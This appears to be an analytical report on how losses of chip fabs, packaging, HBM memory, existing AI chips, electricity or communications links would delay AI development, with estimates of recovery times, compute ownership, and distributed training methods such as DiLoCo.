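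The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also grew fast, but demand grew faster. The world market for HBM roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, because it sold more chips and put more memory on each. American export controls almost closed the Chinese market from December 2024, and the four designers bought the HBM that would otherwise have gone to China.

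The shortage continued in 2026. All three makers had effectively sold out by May, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. In July, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 68%. The shortage also affected buyers outside AI, because the same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles.

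Packaging remained scarce in the meantime. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. Analysts in the New York Times report put CoWoS capacity about 30% below demand. In June, the market research firm TrendForce estimated a gap of about 20%, narrowing to 10% by the end of the year, according to Cortex Advisory. Any such figure depends on how much customers would really buy, and Wei joked that their individually truthful forecasts do not add up to the true total.

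With packaging and memory both in short supply, losing packaging plants would still reduce AI chip output in 2026, even if memory was the tighter limit. Spare packaging capacity would help only as far as the memory supply allowed.

### Why a lost fab takes years to replace

Building a fab means constructing a very clean, stable building, connecting it to power, water and gases such as helium, and installing the machines. Engineers then adjust hundreds of production steps until most of the chips work. Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume output now takes five to seven years. Replacing a lost fab would take less time if the process had already been developed elsewhere and its engineers had survived.

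TSMC's plans for Taiwan suggest how quickly a new fab could reach volume production at best. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, at a site where TSMC already runs fabs of the same generation. The full time could be longer, because preparation may have begun before the announcement.

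Replacing lost capacity after a disaster would probably be slower than a planned expansion, partly because of the machines. TSMC says it foresees no bottleneck in its expansion because it arranges capacity with its toolmakers well in advance, but no one can do that for an unexpected loss. A company that lost many EUV machines at once would have to wait for ASML to build new ones, or persuade other chipmakers to give up their places in the queue. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its EUV output for 2028.

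After the machines start running, it takes time to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Epoch AI estimates that the yield is typically 50% to 85% for dies made with advanced processes. A fab that starts at 50% needs 60% more wafers than one at 80% to make the same number of working dies. Poor yield in packaging is even more wasteful, because each failed package also ruins the good logic and memory inside it. When TSMC introduced a new form of CoWoS for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, yields were low until a change to a mask, one of the templates for the circuit pattern, solved the problem in late 2024. By October 2026, TSMC's yield on a very large type of CoWoS package was above 98%, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

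This adjustment depends on experienced people. Much of their knowledge is about particular machines and faults, and new staff learn it by working beside people who have solved those problems before. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes the difficulty in Arizona as restoring technical expertise that the United States lost long ago. A country that lost its engineers along with its fabs could face the same difficulty.

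Packaging capacity can grow faster than logic capacity where the staff and suppliers are already in place, as it did in 2025, when CoWoS capacity nearly doubled. Moving packaging to another country has been much slower.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in 2020 and began building it in Phoenix in April 2021. It planned to start production in 2024, but in 2023 it postponed the date to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Volume production of 4 nm chips began in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started and about four and a half years after the announcement. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was still increasing its output in July 2026.

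| Arizona plant | Position in late 2026 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Building complete, machines on their way in | Due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Machines due from September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation | No firm date |
| CoWoS packaging | Not yet available | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |

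After the second fab's building is finished, TSMC expects nearly a year to pass between the arrival of the machines and volume output, even though it already runs the same process in Taiwan. The expected date is slightly earlier than previously planned, so experience in Arizona may be making construction faster.

The project also had advantages that an emergency replacement might lack. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan were running normally throughout, so the company could send engineers and equipment specialists and compare results with a working factory. It also had the support of its main customers and the American government. Without the Taiwan fabs, the same work would probably take longer. More money and urgency could shorten some stages, such as permits and construction, but Wei insists that money and government support are no shortcut to mastering the technology.

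By July 2026, TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Even so, Arizona could not make a complete AI chip in late 2026. It had no CoWoS packaging plant, so TSMC sent the 4 nm chips made there to Taiwan for packaging, 聯合新聞網 reports. The 3 nm and 2 nm chips still came from Taiwan, where TSMC was increasing 2 nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. A war over Taiwan could therefore stop the supply of packaged AI chips from Arizona even if the fab there kept running.

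Other companies may fill part of the gap in packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that could cost up to $7 billion, and TSMC has signed a 10-year agreement to buy packaging and testing there. But the United States had only about 3% of the world's chip packaging capacity in 2026.

Under its current plans, TSMC will keep most of its production in Taiwan for some years. It intends to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张. One of the foreign fabs is in Japan, where TrendForce says volume production of 3 nm chips is due in 2028.

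### Could Samsung, Intel or China take over?

Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's fabs produced about 3.8 million wafers of the 3 nm and 5 nm families in 2025, and that companies other than TSMC made about 380,000 of them. The four AI designers also used roughly 380,000. By wafer count alone, TSMC's competitors could have met the AI industry's entire demand for logic in 2025.

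In practice, TSMC's competitors could replace only part of its AI output, and not quickly. Their wafers already had buyers, and lower yields would reduce the number of working chips. The total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for TSMC's share runs from 85% to 95%. The biggest obstacle is that customers would have to change their AI chip designs. They must learn the new manufacturer's process, produce test chips, correct faults and wait for capacity, which Wei estimates would take about five years in all. As TSMC's chief executive, he has an interest in making the switch sound hard, and a company that already had a design on its way at Samsung or Intel could move sooner. Several American companies were discussing such work with TSMC's competitors in 2026.

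Samsung is the only one of the three chipmakers that produces both advanced logic and HBM, and it also has packaging lines. Its main factories are in South Korea, so a disaster confined to Taiwan would not damage them. But Samsung's HBM is already part of the world supply, so using it in chips made by Samsung instead of TSMC would not increase the total amount of HBM.

Intel's most immediate contribution could be packaging. Its EMIB technology connects dies through small silicon bridges, whereas CoWoS typically uses a large interposer. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is working with Google on AI accelerators that could use EMIB, according to Business News This Week's *The Missing Link in America's Semiconductor Revival Is Advanced Chip Packaging*. Wei welcomed EMIB because more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. EMIB would be a substitute for a buyer that has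 logic and memory but no access to CoWoS, though the chip's designers would have to plan for it early.

New companies face the same shortage of experience. Terafab, a fab planned by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, has been in talks with TSMC about using its capacity. TSMC's condition is that it operate the factory itself.

China has a separate supply chain because American export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6% of the AI chips of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China can't buy EUV machines, so its fabs must make advanced chips with older lithography equipment, which takes more steps. Memory also limits production. Chinese companies bought an estimated 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung in December 2024, just before export controls on HBM took effect. That is enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each.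 Once these stacks run out, further production depends on how quickly Chinese memory makers can produce HBM.

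## How far would the existing stock of chips carry AI development?

If the factories stopped, developers would have to work with the chips already made. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running. The second figure assumes that operators switch on a chip one quarter after its sale; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in the spring of 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that designers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so some chips still had to be assembled into servers and shipped before they could be installed.

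At its recent growth rate, the stock would have doubled to about 40 million by October 2026. Shipments that year suggest that growth stayed fast. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU accelerators, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice its second-quarter output and about half of what the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

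These totals are estimates, because most designers don't publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit, because they count peak 8-bit arithmetic and ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model runs for users. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes them, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A halt in production would therefore hold back the growth of inference even more than the H100-equivalent figures suggest.

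### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), based on one exponential trend fitted to all the quarters from early 2022 to late 2025. That period includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 made quarterly sales grow about sixfold. Epoch AI's newer estimate is lower, at 2.5-fold a year, mainly because it starts in 2024, after that surge.

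The better starting point for a forecast is 2.5, because nothing suggests that the 2023 jump will recur. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July 2026.

Both estimates are for the flow of new chips, while the total stock tripled in 2025. If production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, because older chips will make up a shrinking share of it.

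### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to Google's TPUs. All five except Meta rent chips to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so damage to one hyperscaler could take compute away from several developers at once.

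The stock is also concentrated geographically. Using customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026. About 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips, and about 18% was in the rest of the world. At recent growth rates, the 28% outside the United States is about as much compute as the whole world had 14 to 17 months earlier.

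In the earlier ownership data, Chinese companies hold only a little over 5% of the world's stock. Those data exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world's stock, in line with the newer figure. Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad, which neither count attributes to China.

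### Losing the chips or losing the factories

The following calculation compares a loss of chips with a loss of the factories that make them. It is original, not Epoch AI's, and it assumes that the stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. S₀ is the stock today and t is the time in years:

stock on trend = S₀ × 2.5^t

Factories must therefore produce S₀ × (2.5^t − 1) by time t. If 90% of the stock is lost and production stays on trend, the survivors and the new chips add up to:

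stock after losing chips = 0.1 × S₀ + S₀ × (2.5^t − 1) = S₀ × (2.5^t − 0.9)

If every chip survives but production falls to 10% of its trend, the stock becomes:

stock after losing factories = S₀ + 0.1 × S₀ × (2.5^t − 1) = S₀ × (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.5^t)

With today's stock set at 1, the three cases develop as follows:

| Time from now | On trend | 90% of chips lost | 90% of production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
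| Now | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 14.7 | 2.5 |

If 90% of the chips are lost, the stock returns to its old level in a little over 8 months, when 2.5^t reaches 1.9. On trend, the stock reaches five times today's level after 21 months. Losing 90% of the chips delays this by about 2 months, because 2.5^t has to reach 5.9. Losing 90% of production instead delays it by about 2.3 years, to just over four years, because 2.5^t has to reach 41.

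Losing 90% of the chips would return the stock to its size two and a half years earlier. It would regrow much faster than it first grew, because factories now produce ten times as many chips as they did then. The stock would remain short by the same number of chips, but that number would matter less as production grew. If production were cut instead, the shortfall would widen every quarter.

A world that lost its chips would catch up with one that lost its chip factories after nine months, when each would have 1.1 times today's stock, and would have more compute from then on. Researchers also need computing done over time, and the total done in each world would be equal after about 16 months. Losing chips is therefore a greater threat than losing factories to an AI milestone expected within a year, but the reverse is true for a milestone several years away.

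Slower growth lengthens all the delays:

| Growth per year | Old level returns after losing 90% of chips | Fivefold stock late after losing 90% of chips | Fivefold stock late after losing 90% of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 6 months | 1.7 months | 1.8 years |
| 2.5× | 8 months | 2.2 months | 2.3 years |
| 2× | 11 months | 2.9 months | 3.0 years |
| 1.4× | 23 months | 5.9 months | 6.3 years |

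The last row is roughly what would happen if buyers stopped raising their spending and relied on better chips. Each row assumes that the stock has been growing at that rate for years, so current production is smaller relative to the stock in the rows with slower growth.

If growth in chip production stopped suddenly, production would stay at today's high level and replace a 90% loss of the stock in about a year. The stock would also reach every later level a year later than it would have without the loss. Even without a disaster, flat production would reach five times today's stock 2.6 years behind the trend, a longer delay than a 90% cut would cause if production then kept growing. If production fell to 10% of today's level and stayed there, reaching five times today's stock would take more than 40 years.

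The calculation leaves out several things that would slow recovery. It assumes that operators can install new chips on arrival, which would be false if the same disaster had destroyed the buildings and power connections. It also assumes that buyers can still pay for chips after losing most of the equipment that earned their revenue. For lost production, "10% of trend" means that the damaged industry still grows 2.5-fold a year from its new low point, but a ruined fab may take years to produce anything.

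These are delays in computing capacity. Better algorithms could make the delay to an AI milestone shorter.

### How the stock would age

Most failures that interrupt large training runs don't destroy a chip. Salpekar and colleagues' rate of one failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs adds up to about 29,000 a year, or 0.29 per GPU. That count includes faults that a restart or a new cable can fix, so chips must fail permanently at a much lower rate.

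Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that Nvidia's AI chips have a typical lifespan of three to six years, but acknowledges that experts disagree about the exact figure. The range describes how long chips have been worth keeping when better ones were available. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity can therefore about triple its computing capacity by replacing working A100s with B200s.

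Epoch AI has also measured how quickly chips become obsolete. For Nvidia's V100 and the leading designs that followed it, the last frontier model trained on each chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. For notable AI models of every size, the median was closer to two years.

Without new chips, operators would no longer have this reason to retire old ones. They would keep a machine running until it broke or they needed its electricity for a better one, so chips would probably stay in service longer than they do now.

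The stock is also young. When it grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two years old. The table shows what would remain after a complete halt if every chip lasted exactly three years, exactly six years, or if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year regardless of age. The 10% failure rate is an illustrative assumption.

| Time since the last delivery | Three-year life | Six-year life | 10% lost each year |
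|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 years | 64% | 98% | 81% |
| 3 years | 0% | 94% | 73% |
| 4 years | 0% | 84% | 66% |
| 6 years | 0% | 0% | 53% |

Real lifespans vary, so the stock would shrink gradually rather than all at once. The three-year column is probably too pessimistic because it treats obsolescence as physical failure. Under the other two assumptions, at least four fifths of the chips would still work after two years, and about two thirds or more after four.

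The real figure would depend partly on spare parts. If only the advanced fabs were lost, other manufacturers could still supply fans, cables and power equipment. A broken AI chip would be much harder to repair, because a fault in the processor or the memory usually ruins the whole package. Operators would have to take replacements from machines they could spare, though they might also be able to buy some unsold chips from Nvidia and other sellers, which Epoch AI's figures for the stock don't include.

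As operators stripped machines for parts, the largest clusters would shrink or be merged. A developer that needed 100,000 GPUs for one run would have to keep spares nearby to replace failed chips, leaving fewer for other research.

Ageing matters much less if some production survives. If production fell to 10% of trend and a tenth of the existing chips failed each year, the stock would barely grow in the first year. But it would reach the fivefold level only about a month later than it would without the failures, because new chips would make up most of the stock by then.

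### What developers could take from other uses

The companies building the most advanced AI use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a shortage would not have to reduce their research by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, which cover research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
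|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million, which agrees with an earlier estimate of under 4 million. With Google DeepMind and Meta, the total was about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If only 12 million were running, the five companies' share was about half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes.

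The leaders' share has probably risen since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI thought both companies might quadruple their compute that year while the world's stock tripled, which would raise their combined share from 18% to about 24%.

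A developer's easiest source of extra research compute is the compute it uses for inference. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. If OpenAI stopped serving users, it could double its research compute, or lose half its chips and keep research at the same level. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 suggests that about a third of its compute served paying and free users, so moving all of that to research would increase its research compute by about half. At the trend rate of growth, increases of this size would take about nine months for OpenAI and five for Anthropic.

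Chips in scattered data centers couldn't easily join one large training run, because the data centers lack fast links to each other. They could still run smaller experiments or generate the attempts at tasks that models learn from in reinforcement learning.

In practice, developers would probably shift only part of their inference compute to research, because they need the revenue. Demand was already straining capacity in 2026, when GPU rental prices rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a shortage is likely soon, especially for agents that work with long texts. It predicts high prices for the best models and a shift by everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. After a disaster, developers could also move users to smaller models. If OpenAI halved the compute behind its products this way, its research compute would rise by half, and it would keep at least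 some of its revenue.

The larger reserve is the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents that the five developers weren't using at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use some of these chips to select advertisements and posts. Others run openly available models or serve smaller AI developers, and many are used for work on images, biology or robotics. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Google and Meta could reassign their recommendation chips themselves, but they would lose advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid other customers for chips as rental contracts expired, unless a government seized the chips and assigned them.

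Suppose, as an extreme case, that the five developers took over all 16 million operating H100-equivalents, stopped serving users and put everything into research and training. If all five had been dividing their compute as OpenAI did, their research compute would rise about fivefold, a one-time gain equal to less than two years of growth at the trend rate. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, five times as much training compute roughly doubles the time horizon, which past progress did every seven months. The extra experiments would also speed up algorithmic progress.

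The reserve will shrink if the leading developers keep expanding faster than everyone else. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Taking every other chip in the world would then increase their compute by only a quarter.

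## What would the loss of electricity or communications do?

AI chips stop immediately when they lose electricity. If they lose only their network connections, they keep running, but chips in different places may no longer be able to work on the same model. Neither failure destroys the chips, so the delay to AI depends mainly on how long the outage lasts and how much of the world's computing capacity it affects.

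### How much electricity AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Actual use was lower because some chips were not yet running and others ran below full power.

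According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI needed tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026, much of it in the United States. AI used a few percent of American electricity, less than air conditioning (12%) or lighting (8%). If the trend continues, American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of American industry in 2025.

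A power failure at one data center would stop any training run confined to it, but most of the world's AI capacity would keep working. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest sites in November 2026 were Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle (1,037 megawatts), SpaceX's Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW). These estimates cover only the computing hardware, and about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 40%, but even at 40% the three sites together need less than 4 GW. That is 13% of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity in late 2025, and a smaller share of the total a year later.

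But sites are growing quickly. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

Most data centers take electricity from the public grid. Developers who couldn't get a connection quickly enough have installed generators on site, usually gas turbines. xAI ran the first stage of its original Colossus data center this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how xAI later bought grid electricity and used its own generators when demand on the grid was high. On-site turbines can keep a data center running through a grid failure, but they need a working pipeline and expose the operator to gas shocks like the one in 2026.

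Large battery systems run down after a few hours. Conventional data centers also have smaller batteries that last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and they commonly store enough fuel for a day or two. AI training sites don't always have this protection. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no backup generators or batteries for its GPUs because the local grid is reliable enough without them.

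### An outage of hours and a loss of months

With Meta's half-hourly checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, a six-hour blackout would delay a training run by at most about 6 hours 40 minutes, or 0.3% of a 90-day run. Repairs could add to this if the sudden stop damaged cooling equipment or storage. Users would notice the blackout more than researchers would, because their requests would fail until service returned or the developer moved them to another site.

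An outage lasting months prevents experiments as well as interrupting training runs. Suppose half of the world's AI capacity had no power for six months, but chip factories kept delivering and operators installed the new chips as soon as power returned. The industry would do half the computing it would otherwise have done in that time. If capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would then need a little over two months with full power to make up the missing work. Research could be delayed for longer, since algorithms would also improve more slowly with fewer experiments.

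A permanent limit on electricity would be much more serious, even if no site lost power. Operators could then install a new chip only by switching off an old one. At the current rate of improvement in chips' energy efficiency, total computing capacity would grow roughly 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. It would reach five times its starting level three years later than it would without the limit. Growth might be faster at first, while operators replaced their oldest and least efficient machines.

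If half the electricity disappeared for good, capacity would take about two years of such improvements to recover. The initial drop could be smaller than half if operators could shut down their least efficient chips first. That would be difficult after a regional failure, which would affect new and old chips alike.

### Would chips or power take longer to replace?

Ordinary lead times suggest that power equipment would take longer to replace than chips, as long as the chip factories survived:

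| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| AI chips, from finished logic wafers to sale | 10 to 16 weeks |
| Installing the chips in a data center | Weeks to three months |
| 140 MW data center with its own gas turbines (xAI) | 122 days |
| One of the largest data centers, from empty land to operation | Under two years |
| Large power transformer (2025) | About two and a half years |
| Large gas turbine (2025) | Often three years or more |
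| New grid connection of 200 MW or more | Over four and a half years |

The construction time for the largest sites comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* says that data centers in general take two to three years to build and that the wider energy system takes longer.

Large transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a city or an industrial site. Manufacturers build many of them to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Latitude Media's *AI’s power needs are growing exponentially* reports a backlog of orders for gas turbines, caused partly by data centers' need for constant power. Smaller turbines are easier to obtain, which helps explain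 how xAI could start a site in four months.

If 90% of the chip stock disappeared and production stayed on trend, the stock would recover in about eight months, provided operators had somewhere to install the new chips. If the same event also destroyed the transformers that served the data centers, the new chips could sit in warehouses for another year or two.

After a limited disaster, the wait for replacement equipment and reconnection would probably be shorter than ordinary lead times. Utilities could use spare transformers, borrow from one another or move to the front of a manufacturer's queue. A damaged site would already have permission to connect to the grid, so it could avoid the request processing that takes up much of the wait for a new connection. These shortcuts work less well when many places need the same equipment at once, as they might after a severe solar storm.

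After a large loss of power stations or transmission lines, governments would probably restore power to hospitals, water supplies and homes before data centers. A developer with its own turbines and a working gas supply would depend less on those priorities.

### Does power already limit AI's growth?

Several people in the industry say electricity limits the growth of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said some locations could readily supply one gigawatt, but that supplying five would "take some work". Ardestani and colleagues at Meta consider electricity a tighter limit than chips, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tightening bottlenecks.

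The first argument against is that electricity costs little compared with hardware and buildings. On Epoch AI's figures, a 10 GW cluster would need about $150 billion of server racks and $90 billion of buildings, or $24 billion per gigawatt. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.9 billion a year. If the price doubled, the extra annual cost would be less than 4% of the initial spending on hardware and buildings. Anyone who can afford the chips can therefore pay a great deal for electricity, or for unusual ways of generating it.

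The grid also has room for more data centers most of the time, because utilities build it for peaks that last only a few hours. A study that Epoch AI cites found 76 GW of spare capacity in the United States if new data centers reduced their demand for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky expects American supply to keep up with demand, but points out that operators would already be using this capacity if that were easy.

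Despite the shortages, electricity consumption in 2025 grew 17% for all data centers and 50% for those focused on AI, according to IEA data reported by Enlit, an energy-industry publication. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects much slower growth from here, with AI-focused data centers tripling their consumption between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year. Ostrovsky reports that AI data centers' power requirements have been doubling every year. The future limit on growth therefore remains uncertain.

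So far, power has limited the location and timing of construction more than total growth. A sudden loss of power would be harder to manage, because developers currently get around shortages by choosing locations with spare capacity and ordering equipment years ahead. After a disaster, they would need power at particular sites within months and would have to compete with other users for the same spare capacity.

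### Why chips in one training run must exchange results

In a standard training run, groups of chips keep their copies of the model identical by exchanging and adding up their gradients at every step. Without this exchange, the copies would gradually diverge into separate models, each trained on only part of the data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters at several sites. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is:

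10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes

The sites can form a ring and pass partial sums to their neighbors. Epoch AI calculates that each link then carries roughly one full gradient per step. The table compares a 10-gigabit business internet connection with dedicated fiber that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second. The run has 390,000 steps of 20 seconds each, or 90 days of computing, and the sites wait for every exchange to finish.

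| Link speed | Time per exchange | Added to the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | About 20 years |
| 6 petabits per second | 0.03 seconds | About 3 hours |

On the fast link, the signal spends most of the 0.03 seconds traveling through 4,800 km of fiber. A slower link would be enough for this model. At about 16 terabits per second, each exchange would take around one second, which would lengthen the run by 5%.

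### Training across several sites

With dedicated fiber, developers can spread one training run over a large area without changing the training method. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. Each training step for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds. Exchanging a gradient over the 6-petabit network would take about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. No one has tested a run on this scale, and Epoch AI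 expects developers to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them.

Spreading a training run over many sites has mixed effects on its resilience. A power failure at one of the 23 sites would remove only 3% to 8% of the capacity. But under the standard method, every step needs a contribution from every site, so the others couldn't continue until engineers removed the failed site from the run and divided the work again. The long-distance links between sites can also fail, whereas a run at a single site can keep exchanging gradients when an outside cable breaks.

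### Training with less communication

A method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) greatly reduces the need for fast links. All sites begin with the same parameters, and each trains alone for H steps, for example 100 or 500. Each then calculates how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model:

average change = (sum of all sites' changes) / (number of sites)

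new model = old model + step size × average change

They copy the new model back to every site and repeat the process. The usual version also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which improves the results.

With H at 500, the trillion-parameter model would need one exchange per 2.8 hours of computing. The 27-minute transfer over a 10-gigabit link would lengthen the run by 16% instead of adding 20 years. Sending each change in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the increase to 4%. Newer versions send the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

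However, copies that train alone drift apart, which makes their average a less accurate update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. At the 14-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, that loss is a setback of about two months. If each further eightfold increase in sites caused the same proportional loss, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

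Longer gaps between exchanges tend to worsen the results. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared small language models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With two computers, the standard method scored 34.1, while DiLoCo scored 35.4 with 128 steps between exchanges and 36.4 with 512. With four computers, the 128-step version did better than the standard method, so differences this small are weak evidence.

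Google has tested a version that also copes with sites dropping out. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train independently and send parts of their models to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. A group that returns after a failure copies the current model and rejoins. In simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight independent groups spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for the standard method, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

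The researchers also trained real models of up to 9 billion parameters and found no consistent loss of quality on benchmarks. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a related run with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In Google's comparison, the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks and the standard one averaged 64.4%. These results don't rule out the loss that Epoch AI describes. Under the scaling laws given earlier, losing a third of training compute increases a model's distance from the lowest possible loss by only 4% to 6%, which benchmarks could easily miss.

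The largest model with published results that was trained over ordinary internet connections is probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, which were compressed more than 146-fold, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, though it did worse on several other tests.

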